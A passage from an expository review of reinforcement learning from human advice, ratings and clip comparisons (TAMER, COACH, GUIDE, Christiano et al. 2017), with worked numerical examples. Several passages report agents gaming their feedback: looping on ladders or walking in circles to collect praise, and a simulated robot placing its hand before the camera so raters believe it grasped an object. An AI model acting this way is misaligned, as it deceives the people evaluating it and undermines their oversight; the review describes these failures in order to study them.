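Directions like "left" are easy to program because each one corresponds to an action, but the agent has to learn what "go to that corner" and "open the blue door" mean. Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022), in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, treat this learning as a separate stage of training.

The agent first learns to follow advice. A scripted coach gives it instructions in simple practice tasks, and the agent earns reward for carrying them out. Following an instruction is usually much easier than solving a whole task, so this training can be quick. When it is slow, the agent starts with the easiest kind of advice. The coach then uses that kind to guide the agent through tasks, while the program records what the harder kind of advice would have been at each step. The agent learns to follow the harder kind by copying its own recorded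 actions.

Next, the coach guides the agent through a new task. The program records the agent's states and actions, then trains another policy to choose the same actions from the state and the task description alone, so the new policy can work without advice from the coach. This training is the distillation in the paper's title.

On the nine-square board, a coach might click the north-west corner and then the goal. An agent that already knows how to travel to a clicked square would go north, north, east, east, and the program would store four state-action pairs. A demonstration of the same route would produce the same pairs, but the coach would have to make four moves instead of two clicks.

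Watkins and colleagues tried several kinds of advice in two sorts of maze and in BabyAI, a grid of rooms with doors, keys and balls. The agent was a moving point in one sort of maze and a simulated four-legged robot called an ant in the other. The most detailed advice was an action or an exact direction at every step. Other kinds were a compass direction or a waypoint, which is a position for the agent to head for. In BabyAI the coach could also give a subgoal in words, such as "Open the blue door".

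Small changes in format mattered a lot. The agent learned to follow waypoints far more easily when they were given as offsets, such as "three squares east and one north of where you are", than when they were given as map coordinates, even though it had access to its own position and could have converted coordinates into offsets by subtraction.

In another version of the method, the agent attempts the task alone and the coach adds advice to the recording afterwards. The program then works out what an advice-following agent would have done at each step and trains the independent policy on those actions. This worked at least as well as live coaching in the mazes but worse in BabyAI.

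### What a unit of advice costs

Watkins and colleagues compare coaching with other methods by counting advice units. Each piece of supervision counts as one unit, whether it is a waypoint, one step of a demonstration or the reward for one step. In the four test mazes with the simple moving point, coaching with offset waypoints needed about an eighth as many units as demonstrations, and less than a twentieth as many as reinforcement learning with a dense reward, which scores every step. These figures include the units used to teach the agent to follow advice.

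The coach was a script, and the ratios depend heavily on the unit. Suppose a route takes 200 steps and needs eight waypoints. A demonstration then counts as 200 units and coaching as eight. But if the demonstrator makes ten steps a second by holding down an arrow key, and the coach needs two and a half seconds to place each waypoint, both spend 20 seconds. Watkins and colleagues say that treating every unit as equal effort is a simplification. It favours waypoints in particular, because advice given at every step turned out to need about as many units as demonstrations.

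The comparison with reward has a different problem, which is that it counts one unit for the reward at every step, as if a person were typing it in. A programmed reward takes effort to write, but the computer then supplies it automatically. The twentyfold reduction therefore shows only that advice came in fewer pieces than the true reward, not that it was more informative. The agent had also learned to follow advice by training on a reward, which came from a scripted coach that had access to the shortest way through every maze.

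That early training is worthwhile only if enough tasks follow it. Four mazes were enough for the moving point, but Watkins and colleagues think the ant might need many more than the three they tested. In some ant mazes, ordinary reinforcement learning became nearly perfect with a million units of reward, whereas the coached agents levelled off below that because the agent that followed the advice couldn't always carry it out.

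Watkins and colleagues tested human coaches in 30-minute sessions. The coaches were all researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and gave waypoints by clicking on the screen. In BabyAI, the agent had to pick up a key and open a locked door, and it had never seen a locked door during training. Coaching led to a slightly lower average success rate and more varied results than half an hour of arrow-key demonstrations. With three runs per condition, this difference could easily be due to chance. Several participants also complained about the clicking and scrolling, while the demonstrators used familiar keys.

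Nobody could demonstrate the ant task, because a person can't steer the ant's joints by hand. In a comparison with two runs per condition, half an hour of human coaching produced an agent about as good as one trained by a scripted reward with 3,000 more advice units. The method seems most promising for tasks like this, where the person knows where the robot should go but can't make it walk.

The eightfold saving over demonstrations comes from mazes where no person coached. In the one task where people tried both methods for the same length of time, coaching had no advantage. Scripted coaching hadn't clearly beaten demonstrations in BabyAI either, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The study didn't measure the saving in human minutes for the mazes.

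The scripted coach was also nearly always right. When the researchers replaced some of its waypoints with incorrect neighbouring ones, frequent errors seriously harmed learning. They suspect this test was too harsh, because a real coach would notice that the agent was stuck and move the waypoint. Krening's oracle had the same limitation.

### Opinions given before training

All these advisers watched the agent and could react to it. Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, asked for advice once, before training began, and let the adviser express uncertainty. Their task was Frozen Lake, the grid with holes that Erskine and colleagues also used. The adviser rated individual squares from −2 for a hole to +2 for the goal.

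The program turns each rating into three numbers that add up to 1: belief b that moving to the square is a good idea, disbelief d, and uncertainty u. A rating of −2 puts everything except the uncertainty into disbelief, and a rating of +1 gives belief three quarters of what remains. The program then adjusts the probability p of every move that leads to that square. With the rule that Dagenais and David chose for combining opinions, the arithmetic simplifies to

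p′ = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

before the program rescales the moves available in each square to add up to 1. An untrained agent gives each of four moves a probability of 0.25. If the adviser rates a neighbouring square −2 with an uncertainty of 0.5, then b is 0 and d is 0.5, and the move into that square drops to 0.143, or 16% after rescaling. The other three rise to 28% each. With no uncertainty at all, the move would drop to zero. This is fine if the square really is a hole, but an adviser who is certain and wrong could close off a good route before the agent has tried it.

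People find it hard to put a number on their own uncertainty, so the program can estimate it from the adviser's distance to each square. An adviser in one corner of the lake is certain about nearby squares and progressively less sure about those further away.

The test used a 12-by-12 lake on which a fifth of the squares were holes, and each agent played 10,000 games. The true reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, including falling into a hole. A warning about a hole therefore gives the agent information it would otherwise learn only slowly, from games that end without a reward. Dagenais and David report that advice, even when uncertain, improved the agents' rewards and exploration.

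The experiments used an oracle, one human adviser, and two humans who each knew part of the lake, but the human and oracle results aren't directly comparable because the oracle rated more squares. It rated either all 144 squares or just the holes and the goal, about a fifth of them. The single human rated 10% or 5%, which is about 14 squares or seven. The human labelled holes and the goal much as the oracle did, and the experimenters set the uncertainty for both, so the only other differences were which squares the human chose and how they rated the safe ones. If the human's advice helped nearly as much as the oracle's, that would suggest that rating a few well-chosen squares is nearly as useful as rating them all, but it would tell us little about the effect of human mistakes.

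### When sensible advice does harm

In the Atari game *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby at the top of the screen. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) gave an agent seemingly harmless advice before training: "Whenever you are on a ladder, go up." The agent, playing a version of the game with no enemies, started climbing down ladders so that it could climb back up.

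The agent used relational reinforcement learning, which learns rules about objects and how they relate. It described each situation by a few facts, such as whether the kangaroo was on a ladder or to the left of one. To make the agent favour the advice, the program raised the estimated value of "go up" on a ladder above that of every other action. Q-learning then passed the extra value back to the moves that led onto the ladder, and the agent settled into a loop. Agents that walk in circles to collect praise do so for much the same reason, but here the adviser said nothing false and gave the rule only once.

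Golivand and colleagues write that learning deteriorated significantly, but the drop in their scores is less dramatic. They measured policy fidelity, the share of a set of recommended rules that the trained agent followed, and had GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, write the rules. In the game without enemies, agents followed all three rules both with no advice and with the prior advice alone. The figure fell to two out of three only when the researchers combined the advice with reward shaping. With a difference of only one rule, the loop is better evidence that such harm can happen than of how large it usually is. The agent also had little to gain from advice, since it could already learn the game alone.

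In a harder version, where a monkey attacks the kangaroo, agents followed one rule out of four with or without prior advice. Golivand and colleagues then let the agent ask for advice. After each round of training, the program found the situation in which the agent was most undecided between actions and asked an expert what to do there, up to three times in *Kangaroo* and five in *Seaquest*, a submarine game. The agent followed the answers only some of the time, so it could still discover bad ones. With this help, agents followed three of the four *Kangaroo* rules.

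The expert could also say which facts had determined the answer. In *Seaquest*, the submarine has to surface when its oxygen runs low, whatever else is on the screen. The advice "move up" applied only to one arrangement of divers and oxygen, but adding "because the oxygen is low" turned it into a rule for every such moment. Agents that received the reasons followed all four rules in *Kangaroo*, and in *Seaquest* they reached 75%, compared with 44% for agents that received only actions and 21% for agents with no advice.

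General rules can't be the whole problem, because "move up when oxygen is low" and "go up when on a ladder" have the same form, a condition and an action. Golivand and colleagues attribute the improvement to asking at the right moment. That is plausible, but the expert who answered questions about the monkey presumably also gave different advice from the ladder rule, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of content. The researchers also didn't test advice on request in the game without enemies, where the ladder rule had backfired.

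## Rating behaviour live while the agent acts

People who can only give reward will still try to use it to suggest the agent's next action. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal found this in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), in which untrained people taught a simulated robot to bake a cake. The teachers used a mouse to send positive or negative reward while the robot tried different actions. The robot was a Q-learning agent that maximised the sum of the teacher's reward and the task's own reward, as Knox and Stone explain in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009).

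The teachers' signals differed from an ordinary reward in several ways. People used them to steer future actions as well as to judge past ones. They also gave more positive than negative reward, possibly to encourage the robot, and changed how they taught as they came to understand how it learned. Q-learning treats all reward as feedback on past actions. If a teacher praises the robot because it is near the bowl and should pick it up, the program credits the praise to whatever the robot has just done, which might have been putting the bowl down.

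### Predicting the next rating

Knox and Stone (2008) proposed a different use of live ratings in *TAMER* ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). A TAMER agent learns to predict the rating the person would give each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It doesn't add up future ratings, because Knox and Stone assumed that a person who rates an action has already considered where it leads. Ignoring future ratings also removes the incentive for the agent to walk in circles to collect more praise.

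The agent also doesn't need to try actions at random. If the trainer keeps criticising the action with the highest predicted rating, that rating eventually falls below another action's, and the agent switches. This fails if the trainer hasn't thought of the best action. When the trainer gives no rating, the model stays unchanged, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

In a fast task, a rating could refer to any of several recent actions. In Knox and Stone's version of Mountain Car, the valley task that Bignold and colleagues also used, the car acted about every 0.15 seconds. The program treated each rating as referring to a moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that range equally likely. If a keypress arrived just as a step ended, that step got no credit, the one before it got 25%, and the two before that got 37.5% each. The program compared the rating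 with the model's prediction for this weighted mixture of steps and used the difference to correct the model.

In the 2009 experiments, nine people trained agents to play Tetris and 19 trained agents for Mountain Car, pressing one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agents never received the true reward, but the trainers knew what it was and aimed for the highest score. The main training session took about 15 minutes, according to the instructions Knox and Stone gave trainers. After two practice runs, the Tetris agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in their third game. The quickest self-taught program in Knox and Stone's comparison table had cleared five lines by its third game. Some self-taught programs eventually played far better than the human-trained agents, and one reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games.

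The Mountain Car comparison is cleaner because the competing agents used the same kind of model as the human-trained agents and differed mainly in learning from the true reward. The competing agents used Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning. The human-trained agents did better than Sarsa agents tuned for the first three episodes. They also did better than Sarsa agents tuned for 20 episodes, but only for the first five episodes, after which the two performed about equally. Agents trained by the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the Sarsa agents tuned for 20 episodes. Agents therefore learned faster from ratings than from the true reward, but Knox and Stone conclude that well-tuned agents learning alone eventually reach higher peak performance.

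It is a little surprising that live rating worked in Mountain Car, because Bignold and colleagues' judges were barely better than chance with half a second per step, and these trainers had less than a third of that time. Spreading the credit over earlier steps probably helped, but the trainers also had a practice run and far more episodes to correct their mistakes.

### Praise that depends on past performance

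TAMER assumes that a person's rating of an action stays fixed apart from gradual changes, so the model can learn it once. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, but they hadn't tested this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017).

Researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. The dog then behaved that way for two episodes. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third episode, every dog took the detour.

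Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). For the first step of the detour, the median rating was 24 if the dog had been bad, −23.5 if it had been alright and −18 if it had been good. Participants therefore tended to praise the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and criticise it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such ratings with the advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than the agent's current habits:

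A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it behaves as usual, and Q(s, a) is the return if it first takes action a and then behaves as usual. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). On the nine-square board, suppose the agent has gone north once and now usually walks east into the pit, for a return of −11 from its current square. Stepping back south and taking the eastern route to the goal would give it 5, so that step has an advantage of 16. Once the agent has learned to go north from this square, it can expect 7, and the step back south has an advantage of −2. The advantage of going north falls from 18 to 0. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage will therefore praise an imperfect improvement at first, criticise it once the agent has learned something better, and stop praising what the agent already does well.

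The dog experiment fits this model only partly. If an alright dog always takes the detour, the detour has an advantage of zero, but people rated the detour clearly negatively. They seem to have compared the dog's behaviour with the best route as well as with its past behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that ratings depend on earlier behaviour, but weaker evidence that they equal the advantage.

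MacGlashan and colleagues built the algorithm COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans") on this idea. COACH does not model the person's ratings. A positive rating makes the rated action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and silence has no effect. Each rating also adjusts earlier actions, by amounts that fade with time. The lack of a ratings model matters when a trainer's praise fades, because weak praise can make TAMER less likely to repeat an action. Suppose TAMER predicts a rating of 3 for staying still and 2 for moving. The trainer then rates staying still 1, and TAMER moves its prediction 60% of the way towards that rating. The prediction drops to 1.8, so the agent moves next time. With COACH, any positive rating would have made staying still more likely.

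MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of unlearning in TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. COACH learned all five behaviours tested, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three but failed at the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts, such as going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. The trainer was one of the researchers and used techniques that COACH was designed to support, so the result is weak evidence of how untrained people would do with either method.

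*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to Minecraft, where the agent had to learn from raw pixels. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed COACH with ratings based on the reward, the desired policy or the advantage, and found that it could end up with suboptimal behaviour in all three cases. They proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges for all three types of rating.

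### Fifty people and a mouse

Rating with keys allows only a few possible ratings, and pressing them can distract people from watching the agent. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) instead had people hover a mouse over a window, where the cursor's position gave a continuous rating at every step. Fifty adults with no prior training in the tasks or the algorithms rated agents for up to ten minutes in each of three games: a version of Atari *Bowling*, a maze with a hidden treasure, and hide-and-seek, with the agent as the seeker.

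The program shifted all ratings back by one second in the maze games and two seconds in Bowling. The researchers chose these delays from trials on themselves and used them for everyone. The program then added each rating to the true reward. In the maze games, the agent gained 10 points for reaching its target and lost 1 for every step. Ratings ran from −1 to 1, so full approval cancelled the point lost on each step, and an agent could wander without penalty for as long as the person fully approved. Policy-shaping methods such as Advise avoid converting praise into points in this way, although it worked well here.

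In the maze games, agents trained with ratings had a success rate up to 30% higher than agents trained by the same algorithm without ratings, and matched those agents' performance in half the training time. In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well. GUIDE beat an updated version of TAMER by up to 40 percentage points, averaged over all 50 people. However, the TAMER version learned only from discrete ratings, while GUIDE had continuous ratings and the true reward, so the gap doesn't show how much the mouse interface contributed.

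The participants also took six short tests of skills such as reaction time and mentally rotating shapes. The 15 who scored highest trained better agents than the group as a whole. Their agents came closer to those trained on an expert-designed dense reward with no noise or delay, which Zhang and colleagues treated as an upper bound.

### A copy of the rater

While a person rated the agent, GUIDE also trained a neural network to predict that person's ratings. When the person stopped, the network supplied ratings for another ten minutes of training. The network is a simulated user, but unlike an oracle, it doesn't use the true reward or a winning policy. It can reproduce the person's mistakes, such as low ratings for a good route, and it can predict the person's ratings poorly if it had too few to learn from.

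This makes the copy a better candidate for predicting real people than an oracle with random errors, but its network predicts a rating from only the state and the action, so it misses how people's ratings change with how well the agent has been doing. Suppose a person rates wandering around the maze 0.8 in the first minute, when any exploration is welcome, and −0.6 in the ninth. A network trained to minimise squared error would settle near the average, 0.1, and keep giving that rating, while the person would presumably become even stricter.

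Zhang and colleagues checked the copies mainly by looking at their ratings for episodes outside the training data, and the ratings seemed sensible. They held out a fifth of the episodes to stop the network from memorising its training data. But predicting past ratings is a different test from teaching a later agent, when the copy has to rate behaviour that the person may never have seen and nobody is there to correct it.

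### Comparing ratings five seconds apart

Ji and Chen (2025) tried to build better copies in *Pref-GUIDE*, using the ratings the 50 participants had already given. They found clips of behaviour that looked nearly identical but had received very different ratings at different times. They think people's expectations had changed, though lapses of attention could produce the same pattern.

To reduce the effect of changes in a person's strictness, the program compares only ratings that the same person gave at about the same time. It takes ten consecutive ratings, covering five seconds, and forms all 45 pairs. In each pair it treats the clip with the higher rating as the better one, unless the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, in which case it records no preference. For example, a person might rate two clips 0.6 and 0.2 early on, but −0.1 and −0.5 after becoming stricter. The program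 would prefer the first clip in both cases. It then fits a reward model to these comparisons, as researchers do when people compare clips directly.

This produced one model per person. For the 15 participants who scored highest on the tests, these models trained better agents in all three games than GUIDE's copies did. Across all 50 participants, the models did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure maze. Comparing nearby ratings corrects for a person who gradually becomes stricter, but not for one whose ratings are careless throughout.

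Ji and Chen therefore combined the models in a second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting. All 50 models voted on each pair of clips, and the program trained a final reward model on the average vote. If 35 votes go to the first clip, 10 are ties and 5 go to the second, each tie counts as half a vote and the first clip scores (35 + 10/2) / 50 = 0.8. This preserves the degree of disagreement, and it worked better than recording only the majority's choice. The participants never voted on each other's clips, so the consensus is among 50 simulated users.

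Ji and Chen found that voting was the best method in all three games, both for the top 15 participants and for all participants. They suggest that it filters out the less consistent raters. In the treasure maze, however, the 15 people with the lowest test scores supplied 29.77% of the winning votes, and the top 15 supplied 29.85%. Each group made up 30% of the participants, so their models matched the consensus about equally often. The benefit therefore seems to have come more from averaging out errors across everyone than from overruling the people with low scores.

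### Beating the experts' reward

Ji and Chen claim that Voting outperformed the experts' dense reward, the supposed upper bound from the GUIDE study, in the treasure maze and in hide-and-seek. The comparison was made after ten minutes with a person and 50 more with the final reward model, averaged over five runs. They published the scores only as learning curves, so the paper gives no figure for the lead. They had no dense reward for Bowling, so the claim is untested there. It also applies only to Voting, not to the models of individual people.

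Fifty people rating for ten minutes each adds up to more than eight hours for each maze game, compared with however long the experts took to write their formula. The formula rewarded the agent for exploring while its target was hidden and for getting closer once the target was in view. This was a reasonable guess at what would help, but the true reward counted only steps and reaching the target. Beating the formula shows that it could be improved.

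In the maze games, agents that learned from both ratings and the true reward did better than agents that learned from the true reward alone. Like the result with the volunteers' marks in Pac-Man, this shows that advice can add to the reward but leaves open whether it can replace it.

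## Choosing the better of two video clips

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested whether advice can replace the true reward by hiding the reward from agents in eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The agents learned only from choices between pairs of short video clips. People made the choices in some runs and an oracle made them in others. The researchers also trained agents on the true reward for comparison.

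### Four possible answers

The person sees two clips, each one to two seconds long, and presses an arrow key. Left or right picks the better clip, up means a tie, and down means "can't tell". Answers took 3 to 5 seconds on average. The program discards "can't tell" answers and counts a tie as half a vote for each clip.

Most of the people comparing clips were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a short description of each task, and for Atari they also had to play the game for five minutes first. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in the clips, so in Atari they were to ignore how many lives the agent had left. For the robots, the instructions ranked the criteria. For Hopper, a hopping robot, moving to the right came first, and height broke ties.

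Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. Scores can drift because a person has to remember what a six out of ten meant half an hour ago, and Ji and Chen had to correct for this kind of drift in live ratings. A person comparing two clips applies the same standard to both.

### Acting, asking and fitting

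Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's output in place of points. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and sends them to the person. It also keeps adjusting the reward model to fit the answers collected. The agent doesn't have to wait for answers, and the person sees new kinds of behaviour as the agent improves.

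The reward model is the average of three neural networks, each trained on a different random sample of the answers. To choose its questions, the program draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and keeps those on which the networks disagree most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead use methods from the statistical design of experiments to select batches of informative comparisons. They report that, after a small number of questions, their results are competitive with learning directly from the reward.

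The program requests comparisons most often at the beginning. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained agent, and the rate of requests then fell gradually, to half its starting value after two million time steps. The agent needs early answers to learn roughly what the goal is, and some later answers about behaviour it couldn't produce at first.

### From choices to a reward

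The reward model gives a number for each step, but people only choose between whole clips. To connect the two, the program adds up the model's rewards over each clip and converts the totals into a probability. If R(A) and R(B) are the totals for clips A and B, the probability that the person prefers A is

P(A) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

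If the model's totals are 3 for clip A and 1 for clip B, the formula gives a probability of e³ / (e³ + e¹), or about 0.88, that a person chooses A. People sometimes choose the wrong clip even when one is obviously better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any answer is random. The probability then becomes 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.84.

The program then adjusts the networks to make the answers it received as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

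loss = − Σ [ μ(A) log P(A) + μ(B) log P(B) ]

Here μ(A) is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and ½ for a tie, and μ(B) is 1 − μ(A). In the example, choosing A adds 0.17 to the loss and choosing B adds 1.85, so an unexpected answer changes the networks more. The 10% allowance limits the effect of a mistaken choice. If A's total were 10 points higher than B's, mistakenly choosing B would add 10 to the loss without the allowance and 3 with it.

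Nine years later, *PrefO2O* (2026), a method for transferring learned preferences to new tasks, still uses the same formula and loss.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a limitation of the formula. Because the formula uses only the difference between two totals, adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change its predictions about clips of equal length, even though it can change the task. On the nine-square board, adding 2 points to every move would turn the penalty of 1 point per move into a gain of 1. An agent could then collect more points by wandering forever than by reaching the goal. The problem disappears if every game lasts the same number of steps, because every policy then gains the same amount. Knox and colleagues think this may partly explain why researchers in this field so often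 fix the length of their tasks.

Christiano and colleagues also removed variable-length episodes, but gave a different reason. In the standard versions of some robotics tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over, so the agent can learn something about the goal even if it never sees the reward. They replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the answers. In Atari, they also covered the on-screen score.

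### People, an oracle and the true reward

In the robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, although their learning was less stable. With 1,400 oracle comparisons, they did slightly better than with the true reward. People's answers were usually a little less effective than the oracle's. Depending on the task, people needed between the same number of answers as the oracle and about twice as many to get the same result.

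The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where people's answers taught the agent significantly better than the oracle's. The researchers had told people to prefer clips where the robot stood upright, and to consider speed only to break ties. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus helped less than this rule. People's answers therefore worked better thanks to a rule the researchers had written, which a program with access to the robot's position could presumably have followed too. The result is good evidence that the true reward is not always the best basis for an oracle's answers, but it does little to show that human judgement added anything.

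The Atari results were more mixed. For each game, people answered 5,500 questions, which took up to five hours. In most games their answers worked about as well as the same number of oracle answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer oracle answers. The oracle's answers themselves did not always match the true reward:

- In *BeamRider* and *Pong*, 3,300 oracle answers were enough to match the true reward or come close.
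- In *Seaquest* and *Qbert*, agents taught by the oracle got near that level but learned more slowly.
- In *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*, they improved a lot but never caught up.

People failed to teach the agent *Qbert*, where the player scores by changing the colour of blocks, and it never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of the game are confusing. The oracle read the reward directly, so it didn't need to understand the clips. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) also list *Breakout* as a failure in their blog post about the experiment, *Learning through human feedback*. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined comparisons with demonstrations in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*.

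In *Enduro*, a driving game, the agent learned better from people's answers than from the true reward. The agent scores by overtaking other cars, which it rarely does when acting at random, but people tended to give credit for any progress towards overtaking. However, Christiano and colleagues report that DQN, a different learning algorithm, does about as well from the true reward alone. The true reward therefore contained enough information to learn the game, but A3C, the algorithm they used, had trouble learning from it.

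People can also misjudge a clip in ways that the agent learns to exploit. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. An oracle that checked the object's position would not have made this mistake, so an experiment using only that oracle would have missed the problem.

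### How a learned reward can beat the true one

An agent can do better with a reward model than with the true reward, and Christiano and colleagues suggest this is because the model's rewards were better shaped. In their experiments, the model gave positive rewards to behaviour that usually led to high reward, as well as to the behaviour that earned it.

The formula for clips makes this possible even when the answers come from an oracle. Suppose that in one clip a submarine turns towards a fish, fires and hits it. The true reward comes only from the hit, but the reward model learns only that the whole clip was better than another, so it may give some credit to turning and aiming. The agent then receives some reward for aiming before it has ever hit a fish. OpenAI displayed the reward model's predictions during play and found that agents taught by people had learned to value oxygen in *Seaquest*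 and to anticipate rewards in *Breakout* and *Pong*.

In the conference version of their paper, Christiano and colleagues add that the scale of the rewards, or a setting that encourages agents to vary their actions, might explain the result with 1,400 oracle answers. They didn't run an experiment to separate these possible causes.

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that a reward model trained on whole clips gives unreliable values for single steps, which makes it hard for agents to work out which action mattered. Their method updates the policy using whole segments of behaviour, and it outperformed existing preference-based methods on simulated robots. *SP3O* (2026) trains the policy on the choices between segments, without a reward model.

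People's answers can improve the reward in another way, because people may judge where a clip is heading. On the nine-square board, this is why a person would choose "north, north" over "north, south", which the reward-based oracle scores as tied. Knox and colleagues model this choice with regret, which measures how far the moves in a clip fall short of the best possible play. For each move, regret is the negative of the optimal advantage:

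A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

This resembles the advantage that MacGlashan and colleagues used for live ratings, but the asterisks mean it compares each action with the best possible play rather than with the agent's current policy. From the starting corner, the best possible return is 6, and after one step north it is 7. Stepping north loses 1 point and leads to a better square, so its optimal advantage is −1 + 7 − 6 = 0. Stepping back south has an optimal advantage of −1 + 6 − 7 = −2. The clip "north, north" therefore totals 0 and "north, south" totals −2. Putting these totals into the Bradley–Terry formula gives an 88% chance that a person prefers "north, north".

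If people choose in this way, a reward model fitted to their answers will learn an approximation of the optimal advantage instead of the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows this. The optimal advantage works well as a reward because every best move earns 0 and every other move earns less, so an agent that picks the highest immediate reward plays perfectly. It doesn't need to wait for the value of the goal to spread backwards one square per trip, as ordinary Q-learning does.

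Knox and colleagues connect this to 1999 work on reward shaping by Andrew Ng and colleagues. Ng's method gives each square a potential and adds a bonus equal to the new square's potential minus the old one's. An agent that goes in a circle ends at the potential it started from and earns no net bonus, so the bonuses can't create the kind of loop in which an agent collects praise for repeating the same steps. If each square's potential is the best return available from it, the reward plus the bonus equals the optimal advantage.

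This guarantee does not hold if the model has learned the advantage imperfectly. If its errors make some loop worth more than zero, the agent may repeat that loop to collect the extra reward.

In the 2022 study, Knox and colleagues tested regret as a predictor of people's choices. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk compared clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Regret predicted the choices better than the sum of rewards did, and the reward functions learned using regret tended to produce better policies.

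It's less clear that regret explains the 2017 results. It can't explain why training on 1,400 oracle answers beat training on the true reward, because the oracle only added up the rewards in each clip. People's answers may not have followed regret closely either, since the instructions told them to judge only what happened in the clip. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one clip ends just before a speeding car hits a wall, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Someone who followed those instructions would choose the first clip. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that training people, and in some cases just rewording the question, made their choices fit a chosen model more closely. The similarity between people and the oracle in 2017 may depend partly on the instructions.

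In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the simulated user compares whole trajectories rather than short clips, because short-clip labels based on summed reward do not match human judgements. Summed reward and regret rank two trajectories the same way if both start in the same place, run until the task ends and involve no chance.

### Why 700 answers can be enough

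A choice between two clips provides at most one bit of information, so 700 choices provide at most 700 bits, about as much as 88 characters of plain text. Allowing ties adds a third usable answer and raises the limit to about 1,110 bits, but mistakes lower it. If the person never declares a tie and answers at random 10% of the time, one answer in 20 is wrong. Each choice then provides at most 0.71 bits, and 700 choices provide at most about 500.

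This is very little compared with the number of rewards an agent normally receives, but the agent learns nothing new about the goal from most of those rewards. In the robotics tasks, the true reward was a simple formula based on distances, positions and velocities. If such a formula is a weighted sum of 20 measurements, and each weight takes 5 bits to specify, the whole formula takes 100 bits. An agent that already knows the formula learns nothing more about the goal from another million rewards. Christiano and colleagues didn't give the reward model the form of the formula, so it needed more than 100 bits, but the goal was still simple.

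The agent needs the person's answers only to learn what good behaviour looks like, and it learns how to move by trial and error. Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper to do backflips with about 900 answers in less than an hour, during which the agent accumulated some 70 hours of simulated practice. If each of the two clips in a comparison lasted 1.5 seconds, the person saw 45 minutes of behaviour, or about 1% of the total.

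*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) gives a theoretical version of this argument. In its method, the agent first explores without a reward, then asks a person about the reward of selected state-action pairs. The bound on the number of questions grows with the length of the task and with the square of a measure of how complex the reward function can be. It has no separate term for how difficult the task's physics is to learn. The bound doesn't apply directly to the 2017 experiment, because the person answers questions about rewards rather than comparing clips.

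For the backflip, answering questions was also quicker than writing a reward function. OpenAI reports that its researchers spent two hours writing one by hand, and that it produced a much less elegant backflip. The people who judged elegance had also built the method, but the time saving is plausible. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues estimated that a run cost about $25 in computing, while 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Reducing the number of answers much further would therefore save little money compared with the cost of training.

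### How far to trust the comparison

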